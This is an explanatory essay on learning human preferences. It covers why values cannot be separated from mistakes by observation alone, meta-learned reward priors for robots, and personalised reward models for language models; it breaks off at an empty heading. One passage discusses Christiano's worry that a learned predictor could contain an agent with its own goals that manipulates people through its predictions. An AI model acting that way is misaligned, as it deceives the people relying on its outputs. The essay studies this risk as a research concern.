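The worst errors occurred when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could have taken a better route and also overlooked some of the poor routes that were available. The loss then averaged 2.1 points and reached as much as 24.7. In one example, a person who could choose only between two bad routes took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that all the alternatives were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long walks. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a generous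 set of options, which makes this combination of errors less likely.

### Inferring wants and mistakes together

Nobody can list all the ways in which people misjudge gaps, overlook packets or forget about gravity. A natural idea is to have the learner infer them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The person's policy π is then

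π = p(R)

The learner takes the person's policy, π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that π specifies what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behavior can't help.

Without more assumptions, a learner cannot tell a person's values from their mistakes by observing their behaviour. Any reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems. They compare it to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

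The usual way around such theorems is to prefer simpler explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points that lie on a line, but the straight line is the simplest, and it usually predicts the eleventh point. Perhaps the explanation that someone wants the vase intact and misjudges gaps is likewise simpler than the alternatives.

The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior based on this measure halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit of complexity. No program can calculate this complexity for every candidate, so real learners can only approximate the prior.

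### Why the wrong explanations are so short

Armstrong and Mindermann found three "degenerate" explanations that are always close to the shortest possible:

- The indifferent planner does whatever the person does, whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The owner wants nothing.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The owner wanted to break every vase they broke.
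- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The owner hates everything they do and always does it.

The last explanation fits because its two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R).

These explanations are short because they can be built from any planner and reward function that fit the person, including the sensible pair. It takes only a few extra bits of program to run the planner on the reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more to turn the policy into one of the three degenerate pairs. For example, "give 1 point if the action is what the policy would do" completely defines the greedy planner's reward. A degenerate pair is therefore never more than a fixed number of bits longer than the sensible one, however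 complicated the person is.

Simplicity doesn't necessarily favor the sensible pair. The most compact way to generate the owner's millions of possible actions may well involve a goal and a few bad habits, but the degenerate pairs can contain that same compact program. They run it to compute what the owner does, then relabel the result as pure habit or perfect success.

The same reasoning applies to the opposite of the owner's true reward function. If p and R fit the owner's behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe someone who wants breakages and delays but is systematically bad at getting them. The two descriptions differ by two minus signs, and a program that looks for the largest value is as long as one that looks for the smallest, so simplicity gives little or no reason to choose between them.

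The proof leaves a gap for the three degenerate pairs. It shows that they are within a fixed number of bits of the shortest explanation, but under this prior each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If the sensible pair is the shortest of all and a degenerate pair is 20 bits longer, the sensible pair starts out about a million times more probable, and feedback can't change those odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one, but they state this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

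A full account of someone's values and mistakes also has to settle questions that their behaviour leaves open. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to certain gambling problems are rational. Some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The account therefore includes information about whoever is judging the person, which the person's behaviour does not contain. This is a good reason to expect the account to be longer, but nobody has measured how many bits it adds.

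### A machine with three buttons

Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent H can press button B(0) or button B(1), and an outside observer can press button X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. Whenever the observer presses X, H switches to the other button. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts down.

Three reward functions seem natural. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of B(0) while X has been pressed an even number of times, and presses of B(1) while X has been pressed an odd number of times. If H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth, H scores 6 out of 10 under R(0), 4 under R(1) and 10 under R(2).

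We know H's entire program, and it is consistent with all three scores, but pressing X means something different under each. Under R(0), pressing X is like coercive brain surgery that stops H from doing what it wants. Under R(1), it frees H from annoying social obligations. Under R(2), it changes which button H enjoys, and H is rational throughout.

An observer who wants to help H should never press X under R(0), should press it at once under R(1), and needn't care under R(2). Simplicity doesn't settle which reward function H has. R(2) is slightly longer than the other two, but it goes with a simpler planner because H makes no mistakes under R(2).

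Some readers replied that H has no values at all, and compared asking about them to asking what a retractable pen wants. Armstrong answered that H is an illustration, not the proof, and that random influences affect many human values in much the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann give advertising as a practical example. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as proof that they like the products has in effect adopted R(2).

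### Other measures of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair of planner and reward is the single character "0" and the program for every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign, have short programs. This requirement is reasonable, because a designer would need to know which pair was right before writing such a language.

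Counting running time as well as length still doesn't favour the sensible pair. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the person's policy. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to check every action, but a short addition lets it detect this kind of reward and skip the check. Penalising complexity in only one half of the pair also fails, because the indifferent planner is paired with the simplest possible reward, and the greedy planner is itself about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

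In practice, learners are usually neural networks, whose bias toward simplicity comes from settings such as weight decay. Introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to such methods, but he still took the proof as a sign that they would also be insufficient.

Weight decay cannot favour a reward over its opposite when one network represents the reward and another represents the planner, which takes the reward network's output as its input. Reversing the signs of the reward network's final weights and of the planner's weights on that input changes neither the predicted behaviour nor the size of any weight. How networks treat the three degenerate pairs is less clear, because it depends on the size of each network and how strongly the designer penalises it.

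In practice, the starting point of training breaks the tie. One method, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising, starts the planner close to noisy rationality and then adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Training that starts there is unlikely to end with a model of someone who always does the opposite of what they want. By choosing this starting point, the designer assumes that people are roughly rational.

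### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern what someone values or what counts as their mistake, and observation alone cannot settle them. People make them constantly. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet we often agree about who is being irrational, so we must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

Whether a few obvious assumptions would be enough to tell values apart from mistakes is disputed. A commenter on the repost of Armstrong's essay gave the example of someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich. That observation and the assumption that people seldom do the opposite of what they want rule out the reversed reward functions. Armstrong replied that excluding particular reward functions is easy, but that a vast number of wrong ones are simpler than the right one. On this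 view, adding enough assumptions to exclude them all amounts to writing the right reward function by hand.

In the vase example, assuming that the owner usually gets what they want rules out an owner who loves breakages and delays. But it favours the greedy explanation, under which the owner always gets what they want, including the broken vases. Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward function as well as an effective planner. This counts against the greedy explanation, whose reward function is as complicated as the owner's entire behaviour. The commenter added that this rule tends to pick out simple subgoals, so we might conclude, for example, that someone who works to support their family wants money for its own sake.

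A third suggestion was to assume that people learn. Someone who is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket at first. If they reliably choose the cupcake by the fiftieth time, they probably prefer it. This assumption seems right for food, but it would also treat a growing addiction as the discovery of a true preference.

Evidence about what happens inside a person's head might help separate their values from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at the last stage of a poker hand, with strong cards but a very confident opponent, Bob. She matches his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Alice's thoughts would reveal whether she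 was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But an observer needs further assumptions to use that evidence, because they have to know which process in her brain is the estimate and which is the goal.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Another approach is to collect behaviour from people whose reward function is already known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network turns the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a new state. The network learns from examples how behaviour relates to reward, so nobody has to describe how people behave.

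Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average reward under the correct posterior. That posterior uses the mix of tasks in the training data as its prior. If breakages don't matter in any training task, the training data gives the network no basis for predicting that they matter to a new person.

They tested the method on simulated robot arms. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and put it in a given place, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward that place, as a person might point. A new arm trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The method also worked when the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error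 revealed where the right place was. In a simpler reaching task, it could learn from even a single, very erratic demonstration.

This reduces the feedback needed from each new person, but it requires a lot of labelled data beforehand. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. When there were 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, and the demonstrators circled around the wrong place, the arm covered half the distance in the reaching task and almost none in the pick-and-place task. When the labels missed regions that the new arm later explored, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong places.

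Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns a learner that sees only behaviour, and this learner also sees labels. In these experiments the simulator supplied the labels, so there was no doubt about what the reward was. An experimenter can do something similar with people by assigning the goal. If we ask players to land on a certain pad, we can treat a crash as a mistake, as long as we assume that they adopted the goal and didn't crash on purpose because it was more fun.

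Nobody has assigned the owner a reward function for tidying their home, so someone has to judge that the broken vases were mistakes before labelling them as such. This moves the normative assumption from the choice model into the labels. The designer could instead use labels from assigned tasks, but would have to assume that people go wrong in the same ways at home as in the experiment. The proof also requires this, since it holds only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate labels where no simulator provides them.

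### Universal priors and indirect models

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised a separate concern about simplicity. *Notes on Learning the Prior* summarises his view that ordinary neural network training uses the wrong prior, and that this is a safety problem. The argument starts from universal priors, which give some probability to every hypothesis a computer could run. A simplicity prior based on program length is one example. With enough data, they all lead to the same predictions, but with limited data their predictions can differ greatly.

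Christiano worries that the shortest successful program may describe the world only indirectly, by describing an agent that reasons about the world and tries to predict the data. A thoughtful agent would start with better assumptions than "every short program is plausible", so the data would surprise it less.

Suppose a direct account of some data takes 1,000 bits. If specifying an agent takes 300 bits, and describing the data given the agent's own assumptions takes another 500, the indirect account totals 800 bits. It is then 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the direct account under the prior. Such an agent would have a goal, perhaps only to predict well, and it might generalise to new situations in ways that nobody would endorse. Christiano has said it is unclear how serious this would be in practice.

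*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* replies that an agent that used its predictions to gain power would have to make some of them less accurate, so the prior that predicts best on all the data it is ever applied to would not contain such an agent. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot manipulate anyone through its answers. The essay concedes that it is hard to tell whether an actual model meets this ideal.

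An indirect model that starts to mislead people makes wrong predictions, so feedback can in principle expose it. Feedback cannot resolve the planner–reward problem this way, because an owner who wanted the vases broken and an owner who misjudged the gap would behave identically in every situation the robot could observe.

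## Priors learned from families of related tasks

A designer who sets the penalty for a breakage at about 50 points draws on experience of other homes and other chores. A robot that has already learned to lay the table, water the plants and dust the shelves can likewise work out what the reward functions for these chores have in common and use that as its prior for tidying. Tasks that share structure in this way form a task family.

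### A prior over priors

The exact method is hierarchical Bayes. It assumes that each task's reward function, Rᵢ, comes from one distribution with unknown parameters θ, and that the feedback for that task, Dᵢ, depends on Rᵢ through the human choice model:

θ ~ P(θ),  Rᵢ ~ P(R | θ),  Dᵢ ~ P(D | Rᵢ)

P(R | θ) is the prior for each task. P(θ), the hyperprior, is a probability distribution over possible priors. Feedback from every task updates the probabilities of θ, and the prior for a new task is the average of P(R | θ) weighted by those updated probabilities.

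Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, applied this idea to demonstrations. Their hyperprior covers both the rewards and how consistently the demonstrators choose. One of their algorithms draws many candidate priors from the hyperprior, then uses each one to draw a reward function for every task. It weights each candidate by how well its reward functions explain the demonstrations across all tasks. The mathematics also works if the "tasks" are different people doing the same chore.

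Suppose the penalty for a breakage follows a Gaussian distribution across chores, and in the chores the robot knows, it averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 5. The robot then starts learning to tidy with a weight of −50 on breakages, without anyone specifying that number. Now suppose the new demonstrations suggest a weight of 0, with a standard error of 20. Combining this estimate with the prior gives a weight of −47. If the penalties in earlier chores had varied with a standard deviation of 50, the same evidence would have moved the weight to −7. The average penalty in earlier chores therefore sets the robot's starting weight, and the spread of those penalties determines how much evidence it takes to change that weight.

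Sometimes nobody has recorded which demonstrations belong to which task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that groups demonstrations by the reward functions that probably produced them. The method uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of grouping data that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025), a network infers a hidden task variable from each demonstration, even though the frequency of each kind of task is unknown.

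### Learning where to start

Averaging over all possible priors is impractical when the reward function is a large neural network. Meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a new one takes few examples, offers an approximation. A widely used version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), looks for starting weights θ from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn any task in the family. It splits each training task's feedback into two parts. The inner step adapts the weights to the first part,

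φᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where L is the negative log likelihood of the feedback and α is the step size. The outer step then adjusts θ so that the adapted weights φᵢ predict the second part better, summed over all the training tasks.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that MAML approximates the hierarchical calculation. It uses a single best θ instead of a distribution over θ, and a single φᵢ instead of a distribution over each task's reward function.

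The starting point acts as a prior because the inner steps stop early. Take one weight and a quadratic loss with curvature h and its minimum at φ*. After k steps from θ, the weight is

φ* + (1 − αh)ᵏ (θ − φ*)

This is exactly the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on θ with variance ((1 − αh)⁻ᵏ − 1)/h. If αh is 0.1, one step moves the weight 10% of the way from θ to φ*, and 20 steps move it 88% of the way. The prior equivalent to 20 steps has a standard deviation about eight times that of the prior equivalent to one step. A weight that the feedback doesn't affect still stays at its starting value, but that value now comes from the training tasks.

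Grant and colleagues prove the equivalence for linear regression with squared error, where the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the equivalence is only approximate and holds only near θ. For deep networks the approximation is rough, and the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any simple posterior.

### Household tasks from five demonstrations

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applies MAML to inverse reinforcement learning in a method called MandRIL. The reward function is a network that takes images as input, and the likelihood comes from the trajectory model of Ziebart and colleagues. Each inner step raises the reward of places the demonstrator visits more often than the current reward function predicts, and lowers the reward of places the demonstrator visits less often. The outer step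 measures how well the adapted reward explains other demonstrations of the same task. Both steps compute the best policy for the current reward, which requires knowing how every training environment works.

One test used simulated houses. In navigation tasks, the agent had to reach an object or a room. In fetching tasks, it had to pick something up and take it elsewhere, such as a cup to the bedroom. Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training, 236 used the same houses with new combinations of objects and places, and 173 used new houses.

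With five demonstrations of each new task, MandRIL succeeded 77.3% of the time in the familiar houses, compared with 65.4% for learning each task from scratch. A third method, which trained one network on all the training tasks together and then fine-tuned it on the five demonstrations, succeeded only 60.8% of the time. Although it used the same shared data as MandRIL, training on that data first made it do worse than learning from scratch. In the new houses, MandRIL succeeded 82.6% of the time, learning from scratch 76.5%, and the fine-tuned network 73.3%.

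Ordinary pretraining looks for a single reward function that best fits all the training tasks, regardless of how easily it will adapt. MandRIL's starting reward had a success rate of only 20.7% before it had seen any demonstrations of the new task, but it was useful because five demonstrations could improve it so much.

The success rates by task suggest a smaller improvement over learning from scratch than the totals do. In the familiar houses, MandRIL succeeded in 90.7% of navigation tasks and 52.3% of fetching tasks, compared with 87.9% and 42.4% from scratch. The other methods' totals are close to the average of their two rates. If MandRIL's total were calculated the same way, it would be about 72%, which is roughly six points higher than learning from scratch instead of twelve.

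Xu and colleagues also built a "sprite world", a grid map with pictures of units and buildings from the game StarCraft. Each task used three of 100 pictures, one as the goal and two as obstacles. The learner lost 8 points for entering an obstacle, 2 for a grass tile and 1 for a dirt tile. It saw the map only as an image. After watching demonstrations in one arrangement of the objects, it had to act in another, so memorising the route didn't help. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even when the pictures were new to it, while the other methods mostly learned the demonstrated map and failed on the rearranged one. With about 20 demonstrations, learning from scratch did as well as MandRIL. In this family of tasks, the learned prior therefore saved at most about 20 demonstrations per task, after training on 1,000 environments.

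### Fewer questions about a new task

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, did the same with comparisons. They trained a reward model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening and pushing things, and then adapted it to six new ones. They used 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into place. The arm succeeded almost every time on nearly all six tasks, with a twentieth of the comparisons given to PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from scratch. On three of the tasks, half as many comparisons worked almost as well.

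A program that knew the true reward answered those questions, but there were few enough of them to try with people. One expert user taught a simulated point to reach a target with 36 answers and a two-jointed arm with 48. Teaching the window-closing task took 64 answers and about 45 minutes, while PEBBLE never learned it from the same number of answers. Three more users each gave 48 answers for the two-jointed arm, and all three did better with the pretrained reward than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the intended reward.

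The prior also made the questions easier to answer. With PEBBLE, one of the last questions about closing the window was a choice between two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The pretrained reward led the arm towards objects, so at the same stage the user could choose between a closed window and an open one. With the pretrained reward, the user skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes in the window and door tasks.

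After each round of questions, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapted it again to all the answers so far. Continuing from the last round's weights gave worse results. Under the Gaussian approximation, resetting keeps the prior centred on the weights learned from the training tasks, whereas continuing lets the influence of those tasks fade with each round.

Only the new tasks need fewer comparisons. The ten training tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. If people had to supply these, the designer would need between 30 and 400 new tasks to save as many comparisons as training used, depending on how hard the new tasks were. A simulator can supply the comparisons instead, but only for tasks where somebody has already written the reward.

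*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents ANOLE, a method that needs only ten answers to adapt to a new user. During training, ANOLE gives each task a short list of numbers and learns a policy and a preference predictor that both take this list as input. For a new user, it draws candidate lists from the distribution it has learned and asks questions to find the one that contradicts the fewest answers, instead of learning a new reward function.

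Ren and colleagues' method, ANOLE, chooses questions using a tool from the theory of guessing games in which some answers are lies. Suppose there are ten questions and at most two wrong answers. Before the first question, any candidate could be the right one under 56 patterns of mistakes: one with no mistakes, ten with one, and 45 with two. If the first answer agrees with the candidate, 46 patterns remain, and if it disagrees, 10 remain. A wrong answer therefore counts against the right candidate without eliminating it. ANOLE adds up the patterns for all the candidates and picks the question whose two possible answers would split that total as evenly as possible.

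ANOLE was tested on six simulated walking and running tasks in which the user wanted a particular direction, speed or destination. The answers were simulated, and one in five was wrong. ANOLE did better than random questions and better than a simple binary search, which discards a candidate after one contradiction. When no answers were wrong, the binary search did just as well. In a trial with human feedback on three of the tasks, 6.2% of the answers were wrong and ANOLE did better than with simulated answers, but the participant was judging clips against an assigned direction, not their own wishes. All the comparisons were with other methods trained on the same families of tasks, so they don't show how many fewer answers ANOLE needs than learning from scratch.

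Ten answers that are each 80% reliable supply about 2.8 bits of information, enough to pick one of about seven equally likely options. ANOLE can work with so little feedback because the training tasks have already narrowed what a user might want to a direction or a speed.

### What has changed since 2025

More recent work needs less from the training tasks. A company might have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but be unable to rebuild those homes for MandRIL to practise in. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) needs only such recordings from the training tasks, so the robot has to practise only in the new task. The method's reward function has two parts. The first is a network trained on the recordings to predict, from a demonstration, whether an action fits the same task. The second estimates how many steps the robot is from a situation that a demonstrator would have been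 in, and rewards the robot for getting closer.

Across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this method succeeded 81.2% of the time, on average 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine alternatives for each task. A 2019 meta-learning method that could practise in all the training environments succeeded 11.0% of the time. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the training budget, which was the same for every method, because the older method had to divide it among many tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how good a prior the older method would learn with more training.

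Both limits on the value of shared data appeared again. In a block-stacking task, going from two training tasks to four improved the results, but going from four to eight barely helped. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method no longer clearly outperformed methods that had used no other tasks.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on preferences from many tasks. For a new task, the transformer takes a few preferences as part of its input and chooses actions directly, without gradient steps to update its weights. It needs at most three recorded trajectories, but that can still be a lot of feedback. In the version where someone judges every step, one trajectory in the navigation task contains 100 comparisons. In a robot-arm task with step-by-step preferences, the method did better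 than a method trained on the full rewards.

These methods still assume that the new task comes from the same family as the training tasks. Dong and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, and their test tasks differ from the training tasks only in where the goal is.

### A user who wants two objects visited

The sprite world shows what happens when that assumption fails. Every training task had one goal, and every other object was an obstacle. Suppose the three objects are a factory, a temple and a tank, and a user wants the agent to visit the factory and then the temple, and demonstrates this once.

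The first learner considers only reward functions like those in training, which gives it three candidates, each with a different object as the goal. The demonstration ended at the temple, so the candidate with the temple as its goal fits best. That candidate deducts 8 points for entering the factory and 1 for entering a dirt tile. Under an exponential choice model, entering the factory is then about 1,100 times less likely than taking an equally long path around it, so the learner has to treat the visit as a mistake. In a new arrangement, the agent heads for the temple and crosses up to six extra dirt tiles to avoid the factory. More demonstrations don't help, because all three candidates rule out what the user wants.

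MandRIL is less rigid. Its network can in principle give a high reward to two objects, and its inner steps raise the reward of any place the demonstrator visits more often than expected. But the outer step chose starting weights that adapted well to tasks with one goal and two obstacles. The quickest way to adapt to such tasks is to find the goal and penalise everything else. With one or two demonstrations, the factory would probably keep some of its penalty. Enough demonstrations should remove the penalty, though by then learning from scratch might have worked better. Xu and colleagues did not test a user like this. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better when a new task is far outside the training family.

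ANOLE is closer to the rigid learner, because all its candidates come from the distribution it learned in training. A user who wants something outside that distribution gets the candidate that contradicts the fewest of their answers. If one answer in five is usually wrong, two or three contradictions look normal, and the user gets no warning that the right option was not among the candidates.

Full hierarchical Bayes can infer that this user has two goals, provided that its designer allowed for tasks with two goals in the hyperprior. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform distribution over how common such tasks are. After 1,000 training tasks without a single one, the odds against the next task having two goals are 1,001 to 1. The user's demonstration favours two goals by about 1,100 to 1, which brings the odds to roughly even, and a second demonstration is enough for the learner to conclude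 that there are two goals.

### Shared values and shared circumstances

A prior of this kind treats whatever all the training tasks had in common as something people want in every task unless they clearly show otherwise. Designers often want this. Xu and colleagues give the example of a home robot that should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. If the robot learns this from earlier chores, no owner has to demonstrate it again.

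However, tasks can also share features for reasons unrelated to values. In the sprite world, the penalty for obstacles was there to make the benchmark harder. Xu and colleagues also kept the objects away from the edge of the test maps so that the agent would have to steer around them. A learner cannot tell from the demonstrations whether a penalty was added to make the benchmark harder or reflects what people want, as the same penalty might in a real house.

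The same thing happened by accident when Hejna and Sadigh's expert user taught the arm to close a door. The arm can do this by slamming into the door, and PEBBLE made some progress that way. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as the prior constraining the learner too much. The preference for how to close the door came from the training tasks, and the user had never expressed it. Whether it is a defect depends on the user, since many owners would prefer that a robot in their home not slam the door.

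A standing value can also disappear when the learner adapts to a new user. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated arm to close a drawer, then gave its reward model 200 comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning left high rewards only in a narrow region on the right, and the arm could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. *FLoRA* avoids this by freezing the original reward model and training only a small correction to each layer, often with fewer than 100 comparisons. This protects the original reward, including whatever the new user would have wanted to change but didn't mention.

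More training tasks of the same kind make the problem worse. A thousand homes where the robot always cleared the floor give it a stronger prior than ten homes do, so an owner who wants a child's half-built tower left standing has to give more feedback to overcome it. It helps if the training tasks vary in the preference at issue. If the owners of one training home in ten had wanted some things left on the floor, the robot would have learned that owners differ on this and that it should treat a single demonstration as serious evidence of what an owner wants.

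Another option is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on comparisons and the reason for each choice, which helps it separate the parts of a task. From pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, the model can isolate the wall's contribution and remove it. The model then transferred to a new task without further comparisons, and did so better than two baseline methods.

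Giving reasons and varying the tasks both depend on someone noticing that a feature could have been different. A designer who adds homes with things left on the floor, but none where the robot breaks vases, has assumed that tidiness is a matter of taste and that breaking things is not. These assumptions are normative, and the training demonstrations cannot show whether they are right.

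## Priors learned from other people's preferences

A task family can also consist of people, with each person's preferences as one task. Developers use this idea to personalise reward models for language models. A new user might compare only ten pairs of answers before losing patience, so developers learn a prior from the thousands of pairs that earlier users have compared.

### A few numbers for each user

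The method comes from recommender systems. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where each entry is the item's reward for that user. Most entries are unknown, because each user has compared only a few items. The method usually assumes that the table has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and two shared rows, this leaves 22,000 unknown numbers instead of 10 million.

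For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many of these to give each its own column. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore replace the shared rows with a neural network, φ, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a few scores. The reward for user u is

r_u(prompt, response) = w_u · φ(prompt, response)

where w_u is a short list of weights. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

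P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_u · (φ(A) − φ(B))))

Training adjusts φ and the earlier users' weights together to make those users' choices as probable as possible. When a new user arrives, φ stays fixed and the learner fits only w_u. Bose and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so with two shared scores the learner needs to find just one number.

Suppose the two scores measure how detailed and how warm an answer is, though the scores a network learns need not have such clear meanings. Let w be the new user's weight on detail, which leaves 1 − w for warmth. The user makes three choices:

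| Comparison | Chosen answer's lead in detail | Chosen answer's lead in warmth | Lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | 4w − 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | 3 − 4w |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |

The three choices are most probable when w is about 0.64. If one answer in a new pair is four points more detailed and the other is four points warmer, the fitted weights give a 75% chance that the user will choose the detailed answer, compared with 50% under equal weights.

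Three answers are still weak evidence. The fitted weights make the answers only 8% more probable than equal weights do. If every value of w starts out equally likely, 90% of the posterior probability lies between 0.13 and 0.95. The crowd's preferences reduce the problem to estimating w, but the learner also needs some idea of which values of w are common.

### Where to place a new user

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) implements that idea with meta-learning. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns starting weights that fit a user well after one gradient step on that user's comparisons. In the example, a step of size 0.1 from equal weights gives weights of 0.63 for detail and 0.52 for warmth (they need not add up to 1), and the detailed answer's chance of being preferred rises from 50% to only 61%. The method assumes that most users are close to a common starting point.

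*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents Variational Reward Factorization, which represents each user as a probability distribution over a space of possible preferences. A network turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian over this space and multiplies the Gaussians together, so the distribution narrows as comparisons are added. Each shared score also has a Gaussian in this space, and the score gets more weight the closer its Gaussian is to the user's. The method assumes that users gather around a few styles of preference.

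The method also makes predictions more cautious when the shared scores disagree about a pair. It replaces the lead in reward with

lead / √(1 + π × variance / 8)

where the variance measures how much the scores disagree, weighted by w_u. For the fitted weights in the example, this lowers the detailed answer's chance from 75% to 60%. That seems sensible after three comparisons. But the variance in this formula depends on how the weights are divided, and it need not shrink as answers accumulate. A user who has settled on a mixture of detail and warmth would keep getting cautious predictions.

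*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a neural process, in which one network summarises the user's comparisons and another uses the summary to score any new option. The method assumes that every user's reward function is a random draw from a single process, and that data from earlier users is enough to learn that process.

One test of this method used simulated users who chose between numbers from 0 to 1. All the users agreed about numbers below 0.5, but above 0.5 half preferred higher numbers and half preferred lower ones. The model predicted 75.2% of choices correctly with no comparisons from the user, 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten. If the numbers are spread evenly, a model that knew both groups' reward functions exactly would reach about 97% after three comparisons, so the tested model used only part of the evidence.

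*PerSPL* (2026), by Xu, Wei and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum and adds responses that nobody has labelled. After a first round of training, the model predicts which of these responses each user would like, then trains on its confident predictions as if they were feedback. Predicting this is difficult because comparisons determine only the difference between two scores. A model can score the preferred and rejected answers 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another, so that every answer to the first prompt seems better than every answer to the second. *PerSPL* therefore pushes the average score of each labelled pair toward zero. Without this correction, the unlabelled responses reduced accuracy on earlier users by 3 to 6.5 percentage points. Even with it, the method assumes that the model's confident predictions are mostly right. They can reinforce a prior, but they add no new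 information about a user whom the prior has misjudged.

The simplest approach is to store each earlier user's judgments. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of computer-generated phone screens. A new user starts with equal probability of resembling each of them. After every answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier user's probability by the chance that the earlier user would have given the same answer. The program then picks the question with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of these probabilities. Answering eight questions takes two or three minutes. To predict a choice between two new screens, the program finds similar pairs among the 600 and averages the earlier users' judgments of them, giving more weight to users whom the new user resembles.

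### How much the comparisons add

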